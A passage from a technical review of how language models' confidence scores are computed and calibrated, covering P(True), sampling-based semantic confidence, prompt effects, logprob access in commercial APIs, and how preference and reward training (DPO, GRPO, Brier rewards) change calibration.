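If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The remaining 0.2 belongs to tokens such as "Yes" or "The", which the formula ignores. The method avoids the problems of length and phrasing because the score comes from a one-token judgement, whether the answer is a single word or a paragraph.

Asking the model whether its answer is true or false requires a second pass, in which the model reads the original question and the whole answer again. Ma and colleagues reduced this work by adding the true-or-false question to the end of the original response, so that the earlier computation could be reused. This cut the number of tokens to process by 88% on average, and the ECE was at least as good as the standard version's in 10 of 15 combinations.

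The benefit of P(True) varied a lot between models. On GSMHard, using P(True) instead of the answer tokens' probabilities reduced the ECE from 0.725 to 0.251 for Llama 3.2 3B. For Qwen3 4B, it reduced the ECE only from 0.298 to 0.285, so the model rated its wrong answers as true almost as confidently as it had written them.

Models are also biased towards their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, either as the model's own earlier message or as part of the user's message. P(True) was 0.16 higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered the ECE by about 0.10 and required no training or labelled data.

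### Counting answers instead of wordings

The product and the geometric mean score a particular string of words, but users care about what the words mean. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France and the model could reply "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.3 and "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.1. The product for the last reply is 0.1, which looks like serious doubt. Yet the three replies give the same answer, and together they have a probability of 0.9. In general, the probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum over all the wordings $s$ that express it:

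$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

This sum has to use the products of the token probabilities, because a total probability can't exceed 1 and the sum of geometric means can. If the three replies have one, three and six tokens, their geometric means are 0.50, 0.67 and 0.68, which add up to 1.85.

Nobody can list every wording of an answer, so the practical method is to sample replies. The developer asks the same question several times at a temperature above zero, groups the replies by meaning, and scores an answer by the share of replies in its group. If nine out of ten replies mean Paris, the semantic confidence in Paris is 0.9.

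Grouping replies by meaning usually needs a second model. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) samples five replies per question and groups those with the same meaning, using a smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. It then adds up the sequence probabilities in each group and computes semantic entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many meanings. Entropy can rank answers by uncertainty, but it isn't on a scale from 0 to 1, so an app must convert it before showing it as a percentage.

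Simple counting needs no token probabilities, so it works with any model. However, ten replies take about ten times as much computation as one, plus the grouping. Small samples also give coarse and noisy scores. With ten replies and a true share of 0.9, the standard error is 0.09. The scores also depend on the temperature. At zero, the replies would be practically identical and almost every answer would score 1.

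*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) shows that a few samples can add little. In its experiments, Qwen3-32B sorted texts from four datasets into categories. A label's share among four samples had an AUROC of 0.573, while the probability of the label token reached 0.623 with a quarter of the computation. Classification is a hard test for sampling because each category label has only one wording, so there are no differently worded answers to group.

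Sampling also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten replies, the semantic confidence is 1 even though the answer is wrong. Whether semantic confidence matches the rate of correct answers depends on the model and how its developers trained it.

With open models, the computation can be repeated without generating new answers. Ma and colleagues kept each mathematical solution fixed and used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, to see how much the probabilities of the final number changed. This gave the lowest ECE of all their scores for every model on GSMHard. But it took about five extra passes, and they chose the dropout rate for each model and dataset using 100 labelled problems. They did not tune the other scores this way, so the comparison favours dropout.

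### The same answer after a different prompt

All these scores depend on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang measured this dependence most clearly, by fixing each answer and changing only the text before it.

Kim and Kang used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They also recorded the probability the model stated with each guess, so they could compare the two scores on the same answers.

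The token score's AUROC rose from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the original prompt, and it rose in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The stated confidence was the same in both comparisons, with an AUROC of 0.702. A researcher would therefore conclude that stated confidence ranks answers better if they used the bare question, but that the token score does if they used the original prompt. Counting only changes too large to be sampling noise, the choice of prompt changed which score was better in 8 of the 20 combinations by AUROC, and also in 8 by ECE.

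The flips in ECE occur because the mean token score was 0.149 after the bare question, which suits a model that is usually wrong, and 0.732 after the original prompt, which suits a model that is usually right. The original prompt gave the better-calibrated token score in 8 of the 10 combinations where accuracy was above 50%, and in none of those where it was below 50%.

Kim and Kang also added the parts of the prompt one at a time, with the answer always after the word "Guess:":

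| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| Plus a request for a short guess only | 0.582 | 0.719 |
| Plus the rest of the answer format | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| Plus the request for a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Asking for a short guess made the largest difference. Asking for a probability raised the scores but did not improve the ranking. These results fit the problem of wording. After a bare question, a model might well begin with "The capital", so a low probability for "Paris" partly reflects style. When the prompt asks for a short answer, more of the uncertainty is about the answer itself. In a multiple-choice version, where even the plainest prompt asked for only a letter, the AUROC changed by just 0.043 on average, and which score was better never changed.

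The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models, where the original prompt improved the AUROC in only 9 of 20 combinations. Kim and Kang did not test reasoning models or long answers.

They advise reading the token score under the prompt that produced the answer, which also takes the least computation. A developer who uses a model to check answers from elsewhere needs a separate threshold. Under the original prompt, answers the model had generated from that prompt scored 0.187 higher than answers it had generated to the same questions from another prompt. When the model was given only the question, the two sets scored about the same.

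Earlier research is hard to compare for this reason. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve studies that compared stated confidence with a total of fifteen scores based on probabilities. The studies fully described the text before the answer for only eleven of these scores. Six of the eleven came from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and five from one that did. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated, but they lacked access to token probabilities and instead counted how often an answer came up in ten samples.

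### Token scores against stated confidence

With those differences in mind, the AUROC results still show a rough pattern:

| Test | Token score | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam, GPT-4o (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Medical exam, Llama 3.1 70B (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Short questions, original prompt (Kim and Kang) | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Short questions, bare question (Kim and Kang) | 0.57 | 0.70 |
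| Text classification, Qwen3-32B (Merdjanovska and colleagues) | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Token scores tend to rank factual answers better than stated confidence does when they are read under a suitable prompt. The classification result is an exception, and stated confidence was also better calibrated there, with an ECE of 0.235 against 0.283 for token scores.

Neither stated confidence nor token probability is consistently better calibrated than the other. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* reports an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities in African languages, so neither score was close to calibrated there. In English, the two ECEs were almost the same. Token probabilities ranked answers better in both English and the African languages.

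Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a much larger gap between P(True) and stated percentages. Averaged over their six post-trained models in the usual chat format, the ECE was 0.29 for P(True) and 0.61 for the percentages. But they asked about all four options of each question in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. A model that replied "90%" every time would have an ECE of 0.65 on this test, even if it normally chose the right option. The result therefore reflects how readily models endorse wrong answers more than it reflects the calibration of the percentage a user would see next to the model's own choice.

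Models state only a few different confidence values, which limits the choice of thresholds for discarding doubtful answers. On a dataset of film reviews, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values, and more than half of its answers were given exactly 95%. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that discarding the least confident 23.6% of answers left an accuracy of 97.9%, but reaching 98% required moving to the next available threshold, which discarded 39.7%.

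Their solution combines the two kinds of score. When a model writes "95", each digit has a probability, and so do the digits it could have written instead. The combined score is the expected value:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \, P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \, P(\text{units digit} = d)$$

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with a probability of 0.8 and 8 with 0.2, and the units digit is 5 with 0.7 and 0 with 0.3. The score is then 88 + 3.5 = 91.5 instead of 95. This finer scale gives a developer more thresholds to choose from. On the film reviews, it produced 630 different values, and discarding 28.1% of the answers was enough to reach 98% accuracy. Over all four datasets, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.661 to 0.670, but the ECE stayed at about 0.23, so the scores were no better calibrated.

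It is also unclear what stated confidence measures. Kim and Kang gave models ready-made answers and asked only for the probability that each answer was correct. The models gave the reference answer 0.056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. On one dataset with several accepted spellings for each answer, switching from one to another shifted the confidence by 0.114. The way an answer was written could therefore affect the stated confidence more than whether it was correct.

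In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that stated confidence in four models without reasoning was much better at predicting whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain than whether the answer was correct. For token probabilities, the two abilities went together. The pattern for stated confidence also appeared in four reasoning models. In Gemma 4, Kumaran altered the internal activity specific to stated confidence, which changed how often the model abstained. So stated confidence seems to affect the model's behaviour, but perhaps more as a willingness to answer than as an estimate of being right.

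Across 30 open models and eight classification tasks, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.135 between the two scores on individual questions. The scores should rise and fall together if they reflect the same underlying uncertainty. The correlation is low partly because both scores often cluster near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate. A developer can't assume that one score can replace the other.

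### Which models return token probabilities

In late 2026, the choice of method often depends on access to token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model, such as Qwen or Llama, can compute the probability of every token after any text. With commercial models, access to these probabilities depends on the provider and the settings.

OpenAI's interface can still return the log probability of each output token and of up to 20 of the likeliest tokens at each position, according to *Create chat completion*, its reference page for developers. According to the page, support for such settings varies, particularly with newer reasoning models. The page still lists GPT-4.1, which returned the token probabilities in Toney-Wails and Wails's coin and die experiments. OpenAI set an October 2026 shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, two of the models from the medical study.

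OpenAI's newest models look worse for scoring answers this way. Developers could get around the restriction reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* only by switching reasoning off. In another thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer could get logprobs from both models that way, but the list came back empty when the request also fixed the output format. This is a problem for classification, where a fixed format and a one-token score are most useful. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests to turn reasoning off. If the old restriction still applies, these three models can't return token probabilities at all.

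Dong's 2025 guide describes logprobs as a standard feature of Google's Gemini. However, they were missing from the alternative interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, according to a reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* on Google's developer forum. In 2024, Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because neither offered logprobs. Merdjanovska and colleagues still list Claude among the services without them in 2026. They also list OpenAI, which is too broad given its documentation but probably accurate for its reasoning models.

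If a provider returns probabilities for only the top 20 tokens, the product and the geometric mean are unaffected, because they use only the tokens the model wrote. P(True) needs the probabilities of both "True" and "False", and one may be missing from the list. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.97, "False" is not listed, and the listed probabilities add up to 0.99. "False" then has a probability of at most 0.01, so P(True) is at least 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99, and the missing value hardly matters. If neither token is listed, P(True) can't be computed, and *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes such responses from its results. Excluding them could bias a comparison if the model tends to avoid a plain "True" or "False" on difficult questions.

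If an interface covers only the text the model wrote, a developer can't obtain the probability of an answer the model did not give, however long the list is. Kim and Kang needed such a probability for their experiment. Merdjanovska and colleagues had the same problem with their digits. The probabilities of the units digit should depend on the tens digit, but the interface gives them only for the tens digit the model wrote, so the formula in their paper is an approximation.

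Hidden reasoning further limits the token probabilities a developer can see. OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens but does not return them. Even if such a model returned logprobs for its visible answer, they would cover the final number but not the working, and on Ma and colleagues' mathematical problems the probability of the final number was a poor guide to whether it was correct. Developers can still sample repeatedly without logprobs. OpenAI's interface can produce up to 128 replies to one request, and the developer pays for the tokens in all of them.

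## When a model's answers are calibrated, and what post-training and reasoning change

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives in 70% of samples are right 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Base models that answer directly are often calibrated in this sense, even though nobody trained them to estimate their own accuracy. Models tend to be less well calibrated after post-training, and also when they reason step by step before answering.

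### Early results on multiple choice

Researchers first saw good calibration on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, evaluated Anthropic's base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of tests. When the prompt listed lettered options and the model answered with a letter, the largest models' probabilities closely matched how often their answers were correct. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

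Calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. To use it correctly, a model has to judge whether each of the other answers is right, rather than only compare four concrete answers with each other.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made it widely known that post-training can worsen calibration. Its two reliability diagrams cover part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The base model's probabilities for options A to D generally matched how often each option was right. After post-training, the match was significantly worse. The report doesn't explain the change, and its evidence covers only one model on part of one exam, but later studies have found the same pattern in many open models.

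### Why a lower loss brings calibration

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple offer an explanation that also covers answers longer than one token. Their score is semantic confidence, which counts all the wordings of an answer together, and they ask whether the model's most common answer is right as often as its score implies.

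Suppose a base model gives its most common answer a total probability of 70% on each of a large group of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. The part of the cross-entropy loss that depends on this probability is then −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696 per question. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Because training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, we wouldn't expect an error this simple to remain.

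To state this in general, let $c$ be the model's confidence in its most common answer and $A$ the set of all wordings of that answer. An adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording in $A$ by $e^{\tau(c)}$ and rescales the result so that all probabilities again sum to 1:

$$\tilde{p}_\tau(z \mid x) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c)\, \mathbf{1}[z \in A]}}{1 - c + c\, e^{\tau(c)}}$$

The function $\tau$ can be any rule that assigns each level of confidence a number between −1 and 1. Moving from 70% to 60%, for example, requires $\tau(0.7) = -0.44$, which multiplies the probability of each wording by 0.64. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no such rule lowers its average loss on them:

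$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \tilde{p}_\tau(y \mid x)\right] \quad \text{for every } \tau$$

Here $y$ is the reference answer to question $x$. They call this property local loss optimality.

A short calculation makes the result plausible. Among questions with confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, an adjustment of size $\tau$ changes the average loss by

$$\Delta(\tau) = \ln(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - a\tau$$

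At $\tau = 0$ this curve has a slope of $c - a$. If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive and a small negative $\tau$ lowers the loss, while an underconfident model needs a small positive $\tau$. The slope is zero only when $c = a$, and because the curve is convex, no adjustment then lowers the loss.

Because the condition is local, a model can satisfy it even if a far better model exists. For example, a model that is 20% confident and right 20% of the time satisfies the condition, however little it has learned about the subject.

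The argument may also explain why language models differ from the overconfident image classifier that Guo and colleagues tested. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, developers of language models watch the loss on text held out from training and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care more about accuracy and often continue training while the loss on new images rises.

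### Predicting the answer before writing it

The theorem alone doesn't guarantee that any real model is calibrated. Training must also be able to find the adjustments easily, and a language model has no single setting for the total probability of an answer. To make every reply that means "Paris" less likely, training has to change the probabilities of opening tokens such as "It's" and "The", before the word "Paris" appears.

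It can do this only if it can predict from the question alone how likely its reply is to mean "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect a base model to be calibrated when it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers before writing the first token. Because the model doesn't have to predict which answer is correct, researchers can test this condition on questions without an answer key.

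The argument relies on a full proof that calibration is equivalent to local loss optimality. It also assumes that training leaves no easily learned improvement unused, and a theorem about simpler networks gives this assumption some support. For the last step, the researchers prove that a small addition to a model could make the adjustments if the model can already compute how likely it is to reach its most common answer from each point in the text. This shows that the adjustments are easy to represent, but not that the model will learn them in training.

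They tested the condition by adding a small set of trainable weights to five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained these weights to produce, immediately after a school-level maths question, the final answer the original model would have given in each of three response styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, and step-by-step reasoning. When the added weights predicted a model's answers well, the model was also well calibrated. The predictions were worst for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The correlation is based on 15 cases from one dataset and comes largely from the contrast between reasoning and direct answers, but the theory predicts that contrast.

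### More than 650 evaluations

The main experiments tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two maths datasets, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two factual ones, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. For each question, the researchers put five solved examples in the prompt and sampled 50 responses at a temperature of 1. They then computed the semantic confidence in the most common answer and checked whether that answer was right. They used up to 10,000 questions per dataset and tested over 650 combinations of model, dataset and style.

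| Type of model and response | Factual questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Base, direct answer | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| Base, step by step | Not tested | Underconfident |
| Post-trained, direct answer | Often overconfident | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained, step by step | Not tested | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Calibration had no visible relation to accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple choice. Both results can hold, because Kadavath and colleagues measured the probabilities of answer letters, while the newer result is based on agreement between sampled answers.

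Many post-trained models were overconfident, and a comparison within one model family suggests that preference training is responsible. One team trained the base model Mistral-7B on example responses, then trained the result on pairs of responses in which one was preferred to the other, using a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The base model and the version trained on examples were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. Training on examples still uses the cross-entropy loss, so in theory it can preserve calibration, but DPO uses a different loss. The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't settle it, because it covers only one family and the DPO version had also gone through more training in total.

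Base models also became miscalibrated when they reasoned step by step, this time by being underconfident. They were calibrated on the same maths problems when they had to answer immediately. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the condition above. In their account, a model that needs to work through a problem can't predict its final answer until it has finished, so training can't easily adjust that answer's probability from the start.

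Underconfidence follows from how the score works. Suppose each worked solution to a problem has a 60% chance of reaching the right number, and no wrong number comes up more than 10% of the time. Among 50 solutions, the most common answer will almost always be right, but its score will be about 0.6. If most problems in a dataset are like this, answers with a score of 0.6 are right nearly 100% of the time. A user who saw "60%" would waste time checking good answers, which is usually less dangerous than trusting bad ones.

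### The questions have to resemble the training text

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a model has nearly optimal loss on the particular questions used to test it. Low loss on its training text as a whole isn't enough. Strictly, the theory guarantees calibration only if the model was trained on exactly the distribution of questions it is tested on. Base models aren't trained only on GSM8K, but Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that their training text is so large and varied that they behave as if they had been trained on each of the test datasets.

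Answers with the same confidence can differ in accuracy between subjects, as in the earlier example of geography and tax law. If underconfidence on one subject cancels out overconfidence on another, the model is miscalibrated on both, but no adjustment based on confidence alone can lower the loss on the combined set. Training can correct this only with an adjustment that also depends on the subject, so the model must be able to distinguish the subjects. Nakkiran and colleagues show that a version of their theorem covers such cases and point out that their four datasets are easy to tell apart.

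Improving calibration on a subject barely reduces the average training loss if the subject is rare in the text, even if the model can recognise it. The adjustment from 70% to 60% reduced the loss by 0.023 per question. If those questions make up a millionth of the training text, the average loss falls by only a millionth of 0.023, so the guarantee is weakest for rare facts.

Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as a likely exception. A model that has learned to repeat a popular mistake can have a low loss on ordinary text and still be confident and wrong on these questions. However, Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the answer options. A model that fails the theory's condition may therefore still be calibrated, although the theory gives no reason to expect it.

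The same assumption may explain why the base models that Cruz and colleagues tested on census records were underconfident about people's incomes. Ordinary text rarely contains a list of ten facts about a person followed by a question about whether their income is above or below $50,000, so these models' low loss on other text gives little assurance that they are calibrated on this task.

Kadavath and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. The largest model's predictions were well calibrated on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.864. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction task, the same predictor's scores were uniformly low and its AUROC was only 0.606. Including LAMBADA and other tasks in the training raised that AUROC to 0.853.

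### Long scientific answers

Users often ask questions that need longer answers than trivia questions do. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, built a benchmark from 685,000 responses to science and maths questions. It covers seven datasets and up to 20 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Responses averaged 286 tokens on the easiest maths problems and 2,403 on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions.

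In the first experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, and the confidence score was that letter's share of the probability. Many post-trained models put nearly all the probability on one letter whatever the question, so their scores were mostly close to 1. Mistral's models were an exception. Calibration was worse on maths and expert science than on factual recall.

Models that reason before answering split into two groups. In OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, the probabilities again clustered near 1, and Müller and colleagues observed that these models settled on one option early in their reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the reasoning covered several options, and the probabilities stayed more spread out, with calibration about as good as in the base models or better. The results varied more by company than by model size or design. Training methods are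 a plausible cause, but the companies haven't disclosed enough for anyone to check.

Müller and colleagues conclude that polarised scores have lost the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that no later adjustment can restore it. This is true of identical scores, but scores that all round to 100% can still rank answers, as GPT-4's did on the medical exam that Bentegeac and colleagues used. Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model trained with rewards based on human preferences. It appeared very miscalibrated, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.999 into 0.94, 0.99 into 0.86 and 0.9 into 0.71. At least in that model, the training had mostly exaggerated the differences between scores rather than erasing them.

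The second experiment scored the full long-form responses in four ways. Stated confidence and P(True) both clustered at high values. A third method multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, so long answers scored near zero whether or not they were correct. Only agreement between repeated samples tracked accuracy well, even on problems that required long reasoning.

This last result seems to contradict the finding that reasoning makes models miscalibrated. Müller and colleagues present the result as an extension of earlier work on short answers, but Nakkiran and colleagues had also tested worked solutions, including on GSM8K, and found miscalibration.

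Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. To compare the four methods, Müller and colleagues calculated the correlation between score and accuracy across bins. A score that was always 20 points too low would have a perfect correlation, so this measure can't detect uniform underconfidence. On the multiple-choice datasets, models also judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, and the score was the share of ten such judgements that agreed, which is different from confidence in the option the model would choose. Müller and colleagues also inspected reliability diagrams and judged them well aligned, so the measures probably don't explain all of the disagreement. Both studies still support sampling as a way to rank worked answers, but developers should check the share of agreeing samples on their app's own questions before displaying it as a percentage.

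### Why rewards push probabilities towards 1

As we saw with the biased coin, a reward for correct answers is highest when the model always gives the likelier answer. Training moves the model toward this behavior in steps. Each step samples several responses, compares each reward with the average, and makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The difference between a response's reward and the average is called its advantage.

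Take a question on which answer A earns a reward 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, the average reward is $0.4 + 0.2p$. The advantage of A is therefore

$$0.6 - (0.4 + 0.2p) = 0.2\,(1 - p)$$

This is positive for every $p$ below 1, so the procedure continues to favour A even at $p = 0.6$, where the probability would match the rate of correct answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), a paper on training models to give several answers, describes how maximising expected reward can put much of a model's probability on single outputs.

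Preference training has a similar effect for a slightly different reason. DPO starts from a reference model and compares a preferred response $y_w$ with a less preferred one $y_l$. If $r(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed a response's probability, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ is a setting, often around 0.1. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first of two responses that the reference model considers equally likely. The average loss is lowest when the logistic function returns 0.6, which happens when the ratio of the two factors is $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first response becomes 58 times as likely as the second and takes 98% of their combined probability. With $\beta = 1$, it would take exactly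 60%. If everyone prefers the same response, the loss has no lowest point, and further training always favours a larger gap.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) of Amazon argue that cross-entropy training promotes calibration and that reward and preference training undermine it. They tested this on Qwen3-4B, which had already gone through reward training. For confidence scores, they used token probabilities on four classification tasks and a version of P(True), with "Yes" and "No" as the options, on three tasks with open answers. Further training on examples reduced the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Reward training and DPO on the same data made the scores less reliable.

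The improvement is large, but the training examples came from the same seven tasks as the test questions and included questions about whether an answer was right. The loss-optimality argument predicts calibration under these conditions, so the result doesn't show that the scores would be calibrated on a new task.

The choice of examples also affected accuracy. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when Xie and colleagues used the dataset's original solutions, but rose to 94.6% when they used correct solutions the model itself had written.

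### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Instead of repairing the scores afterwards, developers can change the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to reason, give an answer and then state a confidence $q$. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \left(q - \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\right)^2$$

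A model cannot increase its expected reward by giving an answer it is sure is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

Log loss doesn't have this advantage, even though it is also a proper scoring rule. With log loss in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. An answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, has a reward of 0, so the model would get a higher reward by being wrong on purpose.

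Damani and colleagues trained a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model couldn't always know the answer. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets:

| Training and score | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
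| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, token score | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Correctness and Brier reward, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The correctness reward alone also reduced the ECE, from 0.53 to 0.37, but that was because the model got more questions right. The final ECE equals its share of wrong answers, and its AUROC was 0.50, which is what we would see if it stated 100% confidence every time.

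The token score came from the same answers and was almost as badly calibrated, since the model had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning. But its AUROC was 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.69 for the confidence trained with the Brier reward. A developer who only wanted to rank answers from this dataset could have used the token score.

When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with maths problems, the Brier reward cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. A classifier trained to predict whether each answer was right did equally well, but it required a second large model. Instructions had less effect than the Brier reward. Asking the model trained with the plain correctness reward to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

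Even with a well-designed reward, the choice of training algorithm can leave a model poorly calibrated. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to state the probability that switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell, and rewarded it according to the outcome of real experiments. The ECE was 0.29 with the widely used algorithm GRPO, and about 0.04 with PPO and RLOO. GRPO also reached 0.04 without the step that divides the rewards for a group of responses by their standard deviation.

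An event with a true probability of 0.7 shows why this step matters. Suppose the model's responses all state numbers close to 0.7, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A small increase in the stated number raises the reward by 1/0.7 = 1.43 times that increase if the event happens, and lowers it by 1/0.3 = 3.33 times that increase if it doesn't. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, the gain and the loss cancel, so the model should stay at 0.7. But rewards within a group also vary about 2.3 times as much when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss the same size. Because the gain occurs 70% of the time, the algorithm pushes the number upwards. In a simulation, GRPO drove the stated probabilities to 0.99 for every event that was more likely than not, and to 0.01 for the others.

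These results also show that training with rewards does not have to cause overconfidence. PPO pushes a model towards the response with the highest reward. If that response is a well-calibrated "70%", the model can learn to give those tokens a probability near 1, even though 70% is a good estimate.

Calibration learned this way transfers only partly to new kinds of questions. Damani and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on the other datasets, where the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained a related model with a Brier reward on factual questions and reports an ECE of about 0.16 on such questions and about 0.33 on GSM8K.

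Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tried to improve the transfer by asking the model for its confidence in its reasoning, $c_r$, and in its answer, $c_a$. Their reward is Damani and colleagues' reward minus a further penalty. For correct answers, the penalty is proportional to $(c_a - c_r)^2$, which encourages the two confidences to agree. For wrong answers, it is proportional to $c_r^2$, which encourages low confidence in the reasoning. They trained on maths problems and tested on factual questions and other kinds of reasoning. With Qwen2.5-7B, the ECE on these new questions was 0.50 after training with the correctness reward, 0.20 with Damani and colleagues' reward and 0.16 with the new one.

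Lee and Lee's new reward also preserved more accuracy than Damani and colleagues' reward. On maths, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 59.5% accuracy with the correctness reward, 56.7% with Lee and Lee's and 52.1% with Damani and colleagues'. So a trade-off between accuracy and calibration can appear in practice, even though the theorem rules it out for the best possible model.

An ECE of 0.16 is a clear improvement on 0.50, but the scores are still little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. On the new questions, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, and a Brier score of 0.26. The model answered 47% of them correctly, so a constant score of 0.47 would have had a slightly better Brier score of 0.25.

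## What survey sampling says about a confident number

A model's calibration depends on how closely its users' questions resemble the ones it learned from. In March 2026, a commenter on the forum Hacker News extended this point with an example from survey statistics. Suppose a pollster reports that 80% of a sample preferred apples to oranges, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2 points, but doesn't say where the sample came from. The pollster may have interviewed people at an apple pie festival. The commenter concluded that a model's confidence score is of little use to anyone who doesn't know a lot about the model's training data.

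The festival can do a lot of damage. Suppose that half of the population prefers apples, and that the pollster interviews 40% of the apple lovers but only 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, that means 200 apple lovers and 50 others, so the sample shows 80% for apples. In general, if a share $p$ of the population prefers apples and the pollster is $r$ times as likely to interview an apple lover, the sample shows

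$$s = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + (1 - p)}$$

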